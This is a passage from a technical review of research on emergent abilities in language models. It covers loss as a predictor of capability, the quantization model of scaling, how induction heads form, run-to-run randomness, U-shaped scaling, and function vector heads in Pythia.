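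Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest comparing models on a shared public set of texts, with a correction for vocabulary. An earlier experiment shows that a shared test text is not enough. For *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022), Shin, Lee and colleagues trained versions of HyperCLOVA, NAVER's Korean counterpart of GPT-3, on different kinds of text. They used the same tokenizer for every version and measured perplexity on one set of 70,000 examples from seven sources. The five models below each have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 150 billion tokens, counting repeats.

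| Training text | Perplexity | Few-shot sentiment of film reviews (%) | Few-shot reading comprehension, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 120 | 84.6 | 56.2 |
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| Online communities | 171 | 57.8 | 3.1 |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| Public Korean datasets | 226 | 69.9 | 30.2 |

Always giving the more common answer would score 50.4% on the film reviews. The model trained on online communities has a much lower perplexity than the one trained on public datasets, but it can hardly do either task, while the other model does fairly well on both. The two models have the same size and number of training tokens, so these can't explain the difference either.

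Within a single run on all the sources, perplexity and few-shot accuracy did improve together. This agrees with the OPT results and with the claim by Du's group, which the group limited to models with the same training text, tokenizer and design. Researchers can therefore use loss to measure a model's progress within a given course of training, but a threshold found on one course doesn't apply to another.

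### Equal loss from different training methods

Two models with the same loss on the same text can still differ in what they have learned internally. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used artificial text from generators with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models almost down to it.

Researchers trained two transformers with 235 million parameters, one normally and one with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. Their losses were nearly equal, at 3.204 and 3.206. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors to recover part of a sentence's hidden grammatical structure. The classifier's accuracy was 89.9% for the normal model and 83.1% for the other. For a table of the true probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss,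 accuracy was only 71.2%. In other experiments, larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, noise in ordinary training moves a model towards flatter solutions after it reaches the minimum loss. In their experiments, flatter models also had more useful internal vectors.

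Du's group replies that current language models are far from their minimum loss, and that few-shot prompting does not involve training anything on top of the model. The second point matters because a prompt tests the probabilities that a model outputs, so two models that gave identical probabilities for every text would answer every prompt identically. Training a classifier on their internal vectors can reveal differences that prompting can't. However, models far from the minimum can have the same average loss and give quite different probabilities, because one may be better at code and the other at dialogue. Being far from the minimum therefore removes Liu's particular mechanism but leaves more room for other differences.

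### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

The turning point on MMLU may also reflect the test's question format. The prompt usually lists four options labelled A to D, and the model must produce a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains that this takes two steps. Asked for the colour of yellow corn, the model must work out that the answer is "yellow" and then find the letter for "yellow" in the list, a step known as symbol binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports signs of both steps inside trained models. A model's internal vectors show which option it will choose as soon as it has read the last option, but show the matching letter only later.

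The alternative is the cloze format, which omits the list of answer choices. Researchers put each answer in turn after the question and check which one the model assigns the highest probability, usually with a correction for length. Because there are no letters, a model can do well as soon as it associates the right answer with the question.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used both formats to test a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI during training. With letters, the model's MMLU accuracy stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, but in the cloze format it was above chance well before that. Someone who had used only letters would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the 57 subjects from its first 400 billion tokens. Later in training, letters gave much higher scores than the cloze format.

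Finished models show the same pattern. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest of 15 models scored near chance when answering by letter but above chance in the cloze format. On MMLU, Gu and colleagues report cloze scores of 31.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 37.7% for one with nearly 7 billion, while Du's group describes even the largest Pythia model as no better than chance. Cloze scores may slightly overstate what a model knows, since it can sometimes reject an odd-sounding answer without understanding the question. Even so, the rise suggests that the larger model knew more, although letter-format scores did not show it.

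Learning the multiple-choice format could explain why scores on MMLU and C-Eval still begin to improve only below a certain training loss when measured with a continuous metric. Du's group analysed the probabilities a model assigns to options A to D. If a model can't yet connect letters with answers, those probabilities will stay near 25% each however much it knows. The continuous metric would then reflect a real change in the model's ability to use the format. Since MMLU prompts usually contain five solved examples that demonstrate the format, learning it from them is a kind of few-shot learning.

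In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) taught every model the question format before comparing them, by giving each the same additional training on relevant tasks. After this training, MMLU accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale, and emergence largely vanished, including in cases that the choice of metric can't explain. The additional training might also have taught some content, so the result doesn't completely separate content from format. But it does show that the original threshold depended on how much the models had already been trained on such questions.

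The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the loss threshold, because GSM8K requires written solutions instead of answer letters, and scores on it began to improve at about the same loss. RACE is also multiple-choice, and its prompts resembled those for MMLU, but performance on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues think this is because RACE is easier, since the answer is in the passage. Scores on exams such as MMLU may have begun to rise when the models learned the format, and GSM8K may only have seemed to have a threshold because exact-match scoring hid earlier progress. The shared value of 2.2 would then be a coincidence, which is possible with so few independent tests. Cloze scores for the same three models would help to settle the question.

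A model can learn to handle a question format in general and still fail to give some facts in that format that it can give in another. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of another 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute. They asked for each fact in six formats. If the model had one store of facts, a fact it could already give in one format should be available in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, it wasn't. Facts that the model learned to produce in words usually carried over to other formats, but facts it first got right by choosing or checking an answer often didn't. The point in training at which a model appears to "know" a fact therefore depends on the question format.

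### Later tests of loss as a predictor

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that loss is a good guide to when abilities appear among similar models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) compares tokens and loss quite directly, using transformers of several sizes trained on artificial sequences in which the model must recall an earlier series and continue it. Larger models acquired these abilities after fewer training examples, but all sizes acquired them at about the same loss, except that the smallest model gained one of the abilities at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

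*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the result to models that differ in how researchers expanded their training data. Average accuracy on five language tasks followed a single curve when plotted against loss per byte. On harder tests, including GSM8K, the models were close to chance, so the researchers measured loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, and this also followed a single curve. The objection that Du's group raised against Xia's measure can also be made here, because a correct answer can become more probable without the model becoming able to find it. The study therefore supports loss as a general predictor but does not test the proposed threshold.

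The kind of training text seems to matter more than the network's design. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines how well a model's loss on one body of text predicts its loss on another. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, and replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different design, made hardly any difference. These findings fit the HyperCLOVA results, though they concern loss on test texts, not few-shot accuracy.

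A model with a lower loss can still perform worse on later tasks, depending on its design and training settings. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide network with few layers and a narrow one with many layers were each trained on 250 billion tokens. The wide network reached a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. The value that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best performance afterwards. Both results count against the strict claim that loss determines what a model can do, though neither challenges the broad trend that models with lower loss perform better.

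Chance in training can also affect performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* compares repeated runs on a mixture that included MMLU questions. The distribution of pretraining losses across these runs had a single smooth peak, but the MMLU results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy. If pretraining loss determined MMLU performance, those results should also have had a single peak. The clusters could still be compatible with a threshold if small differences in loss had large effects around it, but loss alone would then be a poor predictor near the point where the ability appears.

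Loss predicts benchmark performance least well when researchers compare unrelated models after further training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared that ranking with their scores on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. Ranking the models by how closely their predictions matched expert solutions gave a correlation of 0.81. This is a harsher test of loss than Du's group's, because the models had undergone different kinds of additional training, which can improve reasoning without improving a model's predictions of web text.

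The averages in these studies also hide differences between tasks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning (2026)* summarises earlier research as showing that loss reliably predicts average error over many tasks but is much less reliable for any single task. Claims about emergence concern single tasks, where a low loss is weaker evidence of what a model can do.

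## 2023 to 2026: sudden changes beneath smooth averages

If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly and at a different time, its average loss can still fall smoothly. Several groups have developed this idea since 2023. It would make both sides of the debate partly right, because the average loss would follow a scaling law and the jumps on single tasks would be real.

### A smooth curve made of jumps

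Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, such as a single fact or a procedure for adding numbers. A model either has a unit or lacks it, and it learns the most often useful ones first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law. If skill $k$ is the $k$th most common, it helps on a share of tokens equal to

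$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{Z},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly skills become rarer and $Z$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each token depends on just one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by $\Delta$ nats. A model with the first $n$ skills then has a loss of about

$$L_n \approx L_\infty + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha Z}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss once it has every skill. This is a power law, although no single skill improves gradually.

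For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $\Delta$ is 1 nat, and the model must train on 1,000 tokens that use a skill before learning it.

| Skill | Share of tokens that use it | Tokens seen before the model learns it | Drop in average loss (nats) | Excess loss still left (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 1,600 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10th | 0.61% | 160,000 | 0.0061 | 0.058 |
| 100th | 0.0061% | 16 million | 0.000061 | 0.0060 |
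| 1,000th | 0.000061% | 1.6 billion | 0.00000061 | 0.00061 |

Learning the thousandth skill removes only a thousandth of the remaining excess loss, too little to see on the average curve. On the tokens that use the skill, though, the loss falls by one nat, which makes the right token 2.7 times as probable. Each hundredfold increase in training text cuts the excess loss about tenfold, so the average curve looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes.

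The theory also includes a version of the fixed-point claim. In it, a language model learns a skill after a number of training tokens that depends only on how common the skill is in the training text, so the threshold varies by skill and by text. The threshold is the same for every model with room to store the skill. This conflicts with the OPT results, where larger models were more accurate after the same amount of text. Michaud and colleagues treat parameters and data as separate limits in their theory, but they acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice.

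The quantization model also mispredicts timing, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). It predicts well how loss falls with parameters but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes a "domino" model in which, with certain common training methods, the $n$th skill arrives after a time proportional to $n$. In the example above, the hundredth skill would take 100 times as long as the first, instead of 10,000 times. The paper doesn't claim that the domino model fully describes real training.

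### From parity puzzles to real text

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud's group trained small networks on 500 subtasks at once. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for the subtask, and the network had to tell whether the number of 1s among the three bits assigned to that subtask was odd or even. The most common subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common.

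During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss fell smoothly. The average also fell smoothly as the researchers increased the size of the network or the training set, even though each subtask had a rough size below which networks failed at it and above which they solved it. This is clear evidence that sharp changes within a run and across scales can add up to a scaling law. However, the researchers had built the data to have the structure the theory assumes.

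The pattern is less clear in real text. When Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens, the loss on some tokens fell at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills, just as most inherited traits depend on many genes. This would reconcile the theory with the results, but it could also explain almost any pattern of gradual improvement. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so the sudden improvements could be noise.

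The researchers looked for skills by grouping 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. Two tokens went into the same group if they would push the model's weights in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. If groups correspond to skills, a plot of their sizes in rank order on logarithmic axes should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty the researchers put at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory, but the test is weak.

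The theory would explain why some BIG-Bench tasks improve steadily and others jump. Performance improves steadily if a task draws on skills that the model learns at widely separated times, and jumps if the task depends on one skill or on several that the model learns at about the same time. Researchers might also be able to forecast an ability by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. But nobody yet has a reliable list of a model's skills or their frequencies.

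### Why one circuit can form suddenly

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly but doesn't explain why, even though training changes the weights by small amounts. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) examined this question for the induction head, the pair of attention steps that finds an earlier match and copies what followed it.

The network in this study was given eight items, each followed by its label, and had to label a ninth item from the same class as at least one of the eight. There were 32 possible labels. Some training sequences used new classes with randomly assigned labels, so the network could get these right only by using the context. It had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier.

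Accuracy rose slowly at first, as the network learned to guess one of the labels present in the context. When the context contains eight different labels, this raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped to 100%. Before the jump, the first attention layer showed no useful pattern. At the jump, each label began to attend to the item before it, and the final item began to attend to the correct label.

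Reddy reproduced this with a model that has only three adjustable numbers, one for each stage of the computation. Let $u$ be the strength of the first layer's attention to the preceding item, and $v$ the strength of the second layer's matching. With $m$ items in the context, the share of attention that the final item gives to the correct label is

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2m}, \qquad \text{where } y = v\,\frac{e^{u}}{e^{u}+m}.$$

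The third number, $w$, is how strongly the classifier responds to the label it receives. With eight items, the formula gives the following:

| First-layer strength u | Second-layer strength v | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 87.8% |

The second layer achieves little until the first is trained, but the first layer's output doesn't help until the second layer uses it. Neither layer helps unless the classifier responds to the result. Training strengthens each part according to how much that would help at the time, so each part improves slowly while the others are weak. Once all three are partly trained, improving any one makes the others more useful, and the rest of the learning is fast.

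The classifier gets the process started because it can improve before the attention layers do. Even with no useful attention, it benefits from learning which labels are present. In Reddy's model, the initial pressure on $w$ is

$$\frac{K-m}{K(2m+1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels. With 32 labels and eight items, this is 0.044. If the context contains every possible label exactly once, it is zero, because knowing which labels are present no longer helps.

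Reddy tested this by training the three-number model with eight labels, all of which appeared in every context. Only two of six runs learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled slowly into a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn the task reliably under these conditions. The easy first stage therefore seems to lead the network towards the induction head, rather than merely delay the jump.

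This is strong evidence that an ability can appear sharply within a run. The sharpness doesn't depend on a scoring rule, because the loss and the attention patterns also changed abruptly. The result doesn't show that such jumps are unpredictable in general, since the internal changes followed nearly the same course in all six runs of the ordinary version of the task. Tracking the classifier's progress would have given some warning of the jump, though accuracy alone would have given little. Reddy notes that large language models may form induction heads by another route.

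### Three directions in weight space

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by starting from the full weight matrices of a simplified two-layer transformer. With vectors of length $d$, the model has $28d^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $d = 64$. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training on a similar task can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is.

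The proof relies on symmetry. The items, labels and position markers are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating them all leaves the task unchanged. The average update must also stay the same under these rotations, which is true only of updates with a very simple structure. Weights that start at zero have this structure, and every later update preserves it.

In experiments, only three of the 19 quantities ended up large, and they correspond to the three stages in Reddy's model. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way but slightly sooner.

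They also proved that the three parts always develop in reverse order. The output stage develops first, because even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes a little of the right label. The second attention layer can then start learning from the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer passes on. The first layer develops last but quickly, because everything that uses its output is already in place.

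The time this takes grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs in the context, so the timing of this sharp change follows a rule. That counts against the idea that such changes are unpredictable or that every model has the same token threshold. However, the proof of the order and timing assumes that the starting weights are exactly zero, that each update uses the average over all possible data, and that the correct label is always the last one in the context. Training on ordinary text meets none of these conditions.

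### Breakthroughs inside a flat loss curve

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) cites an earlier study of sudden changes in language models, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen and colleagues, 2024). The earlier study examined masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words. It linked a sudden drop in the loss to the learning of grammar, which supports the view that changes can be sudden within a single training run. It also found that some breakthroughs depended on earlier ones, similar to what Reddy found inside a single circuit.

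Chen's group studied an ability it had chosen in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues wanted to find breakthroughs without knowing what to look for, so they split up the loss in two ways. They followed the loss on each token separately, and they divided each change in that loss between different directions in which the weights had moved. For a token $x$ and a direction $b$, the change credited to that direction is roughly

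$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\;\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $t$. The first factor is how steeply the loss on the token changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along it. The full method adds a correction for curvature. The researchers chose directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply, then grouped tokens whose credited losses followed similar paths.

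They first tried this on a small transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digits of the answer, because the model learned the digits at different speeds. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one. Grouping them by the split losses raised this figure to 97%, so the method had identified carrying as a skill, which the ordinary loss curves did not show.

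The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the loss on average, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The loss credited to the second group's direction fell for these phrases but rose for similar phrases in lists. The ordinary loss curves for such groups stayed smooth.

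Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs occur throughout training, but their count of hidden breakthroughs is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the addition experiment, 35.5% of the groups had a breakthrough after update 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. The test finds the point where a curve bends most and checks whether it comes after that update. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the percentage measures how often the largest bend came late, not how sharp it was.

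A sudden change in one component of the loss also doesn't imply a sudden change in what the model can do. If the total loss on a group of tokens falls smoothly, the probability of the right answers rises smoothly too, and no test of the model's answers would reveal a jump in it. The study is therefore evidence that some parts of learning happen suddenly within a run, but it doesn't establish that the corresponding abilities appear suddenly. The models were also tiny, and finding the directions of greatest curvature takes a lot of compute for larger ones.

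### A jump can be a matter of luck

Most plots of emergence show one training run at each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* argues that this can turn a gradual change in the odds of success into an apparent threshold. Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some task and a failed one scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most likely score of a single run |
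|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model of each size will most likely see the score jump from 5% to 90% between sizes 2 and 3, but could see the jump elsewhere. There is a 9% chance that the size 2 model succeeds and the size 3 model fails, which would look as if the larger model had lost the ability.

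To see whether real runs behave like this, the researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies at each size with different random seeds. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average accuracy of those runs mostly grew gradually with size, but the most common score jumped at a particular size.

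The experiment also showed a real threshold, at a smaller network size than the leap. None of the very small networks could handle the longer numbers. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the network had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer, though most runs at these sizes still failed. A researcher who trained only one network of each size would probably have missed the first successes and concluded that the ability needed a much larger network.

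The researchers also trained 250 copies of the network at each size on a second task, counting upwards from one number to another. By choosing which runs to compare, they could make the ability seem to emerge suddenly or improve steadily. As networks became wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose because the share of successful runs changed, even though the successful runs kept getting better throughout. A changing chance of success can therefore produce the U-shaped scaling that Wei cited against the metric explanation.

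Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with an already trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce valid answers. At 10%, one group of runs still scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently did so with the 10% mixture.

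This split mostly separates runs that learned the answer format from runs that didn't, so it is weak evidence of differences in knowledge of the 57 subjects. It fits the earlier evidence that learning the format accounts for much of the jump on MMLU. Because the runs shared most of their starting weights, they don't measure how much separately pretrained models would vary.

A grammar experiment that did train models from scratch found clearer groups. The models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct question begins with "does", but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb would begin with "doesn't". The training examples fitted both the correct rule and this one, and the researchers tested 80 runs on sentences that distinguish them. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70% accuracy. With six layers, runs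 were more likely to follow one rule consistently. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

These results make it less certain that abilities appear sharply as models grow, since part of a jump between single runs can be luck. They more directly support the claim that abilities are unpredictable, because near the threshold, a developer who knew the exact odds still couldn't tell whether the next run would succeed. Chance may not affect every ability this way, though. All six of Reddy's ordinary runs learned to use the context, and results varied only when he removed the easy first stage. Chance seems to matter most when a network is barely large enough for a task, or when training can settle on a worse solution.

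### Opposite trends that cancel out

Besides sudden changes like those above, an average can hide gradual changes in opposite directions, as in Zhao's toy benchmark of easy and hard items. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for this pattern in 56 language models, including Pythia, OPT and several LLaMA models.

They used six multiple-choice tasks on which models show a sudden rise. For each task, they estimated by eye the compute at which accuracy takes off, which was about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below that threshold did on them. MMLU's 14,042 questions went into ten groups of equal size. The score for each question was

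$$-(1-p)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the right option, after scaling the probabilities of all the options to add up to 1. A higher score is better, and there is no cut-off that could create a jump.

As compute increased, performance on the easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while performance on the hard ones fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled below the threshold, so the overall score hardly changed. The score rose sharply from about the point where performance on the easy questions stopped falling, because both groups then improved.

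On an easy question about which of four things is made from cacao seeds, the Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. These models trained on the same text in the same order, so differences in data can't explain the drop from 71% to 32%. On a hard question about where heat *doesn't* flow according to the second law of thermodynamics, models well below the threshold tended to favour an answer that would be right without the "doesn't". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a simpler task, such as ignoring the negation, and only later learn the intended one. They compare the decline on easy questions to a known pattern in which larger networks temporarily overfit before improving again.

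Sorting the questions by difficulty might have created some of this pattern. Suppose small models have no relevant knowledge but share an arbitrary bias toward certain answers, which grows stronger with size and then fades. Questions where the biased answer happens to be right would land in the easy group, and the rest in the hard group. The two groups' scores would then move apart and come back together without any change in knowledge. Sorting is probably not the whole explanation, because Wu and Lo applied the same procedure to three tasks on which performance improves steadily and found no such opposing trends. A better test would sort the questions using one set of small models and plot the results of another set.

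The pattern also depends on the scoring rule. When Wu and Lo repeated the analysis with ordinary accuracy, scores on the easy questions still rose, fell and rose again. Scores on the hard questions no longer clearly recovered, because accuracy on the hardest stayed near zero.

The study supports the view that performance can change suddenly as models grow, since overall scores on MMLU and arithmetic still bend sharply under a continuous measure. It also challenges the view that flat performance gives no warning of a later rise. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two forecasts. On MMLU, this method predicted a rise that a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed. However, they already knew where the threshold was and what shapes the two curves should have, and more flexible curves gave poor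 forecasts. They leave open how far below the threshold a forecast could start and still be reliable.

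## 2023 to 2025: few-shot accuracy followed through training

The direct way to find when few-shot learning begins is to give the same few-shot tests to a model's successive checkpoints. Finished models can't show when it began, and the token-loss difference measures something else. Pythia provides 154 checkpoints per model. Before its release, the public could use only one checkpoint of each GPT-3 model, two of each OPT model and eight of each model in the open BLOOM family. Pythia also makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. Two of its models trained on the same version of the text have processed exactly the same 21 billion tokens by update 10,000, and they differ mainly in size, although training also adjusts the smaller models' weights in larger steps.

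### Multiplication and common numbers

Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia models on questions such as "What is 24 times 7?", with up to 16 worked examples in the prompt. They compared each checkpoint's accuracy with how often each number from 0 to 99 had appeared in its training text so far. In their introduction, they describe a "significant phase change" after 65,000 updates, or 136 billion tokens. From then on, they write, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on common numbers, a pattern absent from earlier checkpoints and largely absent from smaller models.

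The multiplication scores in their appendix don't fit that description. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of numbers and the least common tenth when the prompt contains four worked examples.

| Updates | Tokens seen | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 27 billion | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
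| 39,000 | 82 billion | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 136 billion | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 191 billion | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 245 billion | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap was already about 30 points in both larger models at update 39,000, and nothing distinctive happened after update 65,000. Later in the paper, Biderman and colleagues give a better description, writing only that the gap widens over training. The checkpoints were 26,000 updates apart, which is too far apart to show whether any change was sharp.

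The difference between model sizes is much clearer. A gap of 34 points requires an accuracy of at least 34% on the common numbers, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model could do some few-shot multiplication after 82 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model's gap never reached 13 points in 300 billion tokens, presumably because it rarely multiplied correctly. Without examples in the prompt, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's gap stayed below 11 points throughout training.

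Frequency may not be the only cause, because the most common numbers probably include small and round ones such as 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Whatever the cause, few-shot multiplication appeared earlier in training for some numbers than for others, even within a single model.

### Heads that carry the task

A model that translates from examples has to represent the task somewhere while it processes the last word of the prompt. Todd and colleagues and, independently, Hendel and colleagues found that much of this information sits in a *function vector*, a compact vector that researchers can extract from certain attention heads and add to the model's computation on another prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives a simple recipe. For a prompt $p$ with worked examples, add up the outputs $a(p)$ of these heads at the last token:

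$$v(p) = \sum_{a} a(p).$$

Then run the model on a prompt without examples and add this vector to the model's own internal vector $h$ at some layer, multiplied by a scaling factor $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v(p).$$

If $v$ encodes the task of giving opposites, the model should now complete "hot:" with "cold", although nothing in the new prompt mentions opposites.

Yin and Steinhardt looked for the responsible heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2 and one from Llama 2. Their method damages a prompt and then tests which heads can repair it:

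1. Record the average output $\bar{a}$ of each head over many intact prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers among the ten worked examples, so that "hot: small, big: cold" no longer demonstrates a task, and measure the probability of the right answer to the final question.
3. Replace the output of one head with its average from step 1 and measure the probability again.

The *function vector score* of the head is the improvement,

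$$S(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}),$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the damaged prompt and $y$ the right answer, averaged over prompts and tasks. Yin and Steinhardt call the top 2% of heads by this score function vector heads. As a check, they summed the average outputs of these heads and added the result to damaged prompts. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, though not in Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model.

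### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

The top 2% of heads by function vector score and the top 2% by induction score hardly overlapped. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and the others had an overlap of 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated: in most models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Someone who removes the top induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that help encode the task, and may attribute those heads' contribution to induction.

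To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average, which disturbs later layers less than replacing it with zeros, as Olsson's group did. They identified the function vector heads on 26 tasks and tested accuracy on 19 others.

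Without exclusion, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy the most, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which helps explain why earlier studies of small models attributed so much to induction heads.

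The token-loss difference depended more on induction heads, but only in models above about 345 million parameters. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

The comparison slightly favors function vector heads, because they are selected for their effect on right answers to few-shot prompts, while induction heads are selected for where they attend in random text. Function vector heads should therefore matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. But this doesn't explain the more surprising part of the result, that induction heads matter no more than random ones.

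*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between function vector heads and induction heads in newer models. The study trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer, one started with few layers and gained more by copying them, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, disabling function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while disabling induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But the two unusual models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, including on few-shot tasks, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends on how a model is built and not only on its size.

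### Induction heads first, function vector heads later

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around update 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off. Function vector heads appeared around update 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when the induction heads appeared, then rose gradually for the rest of the run.

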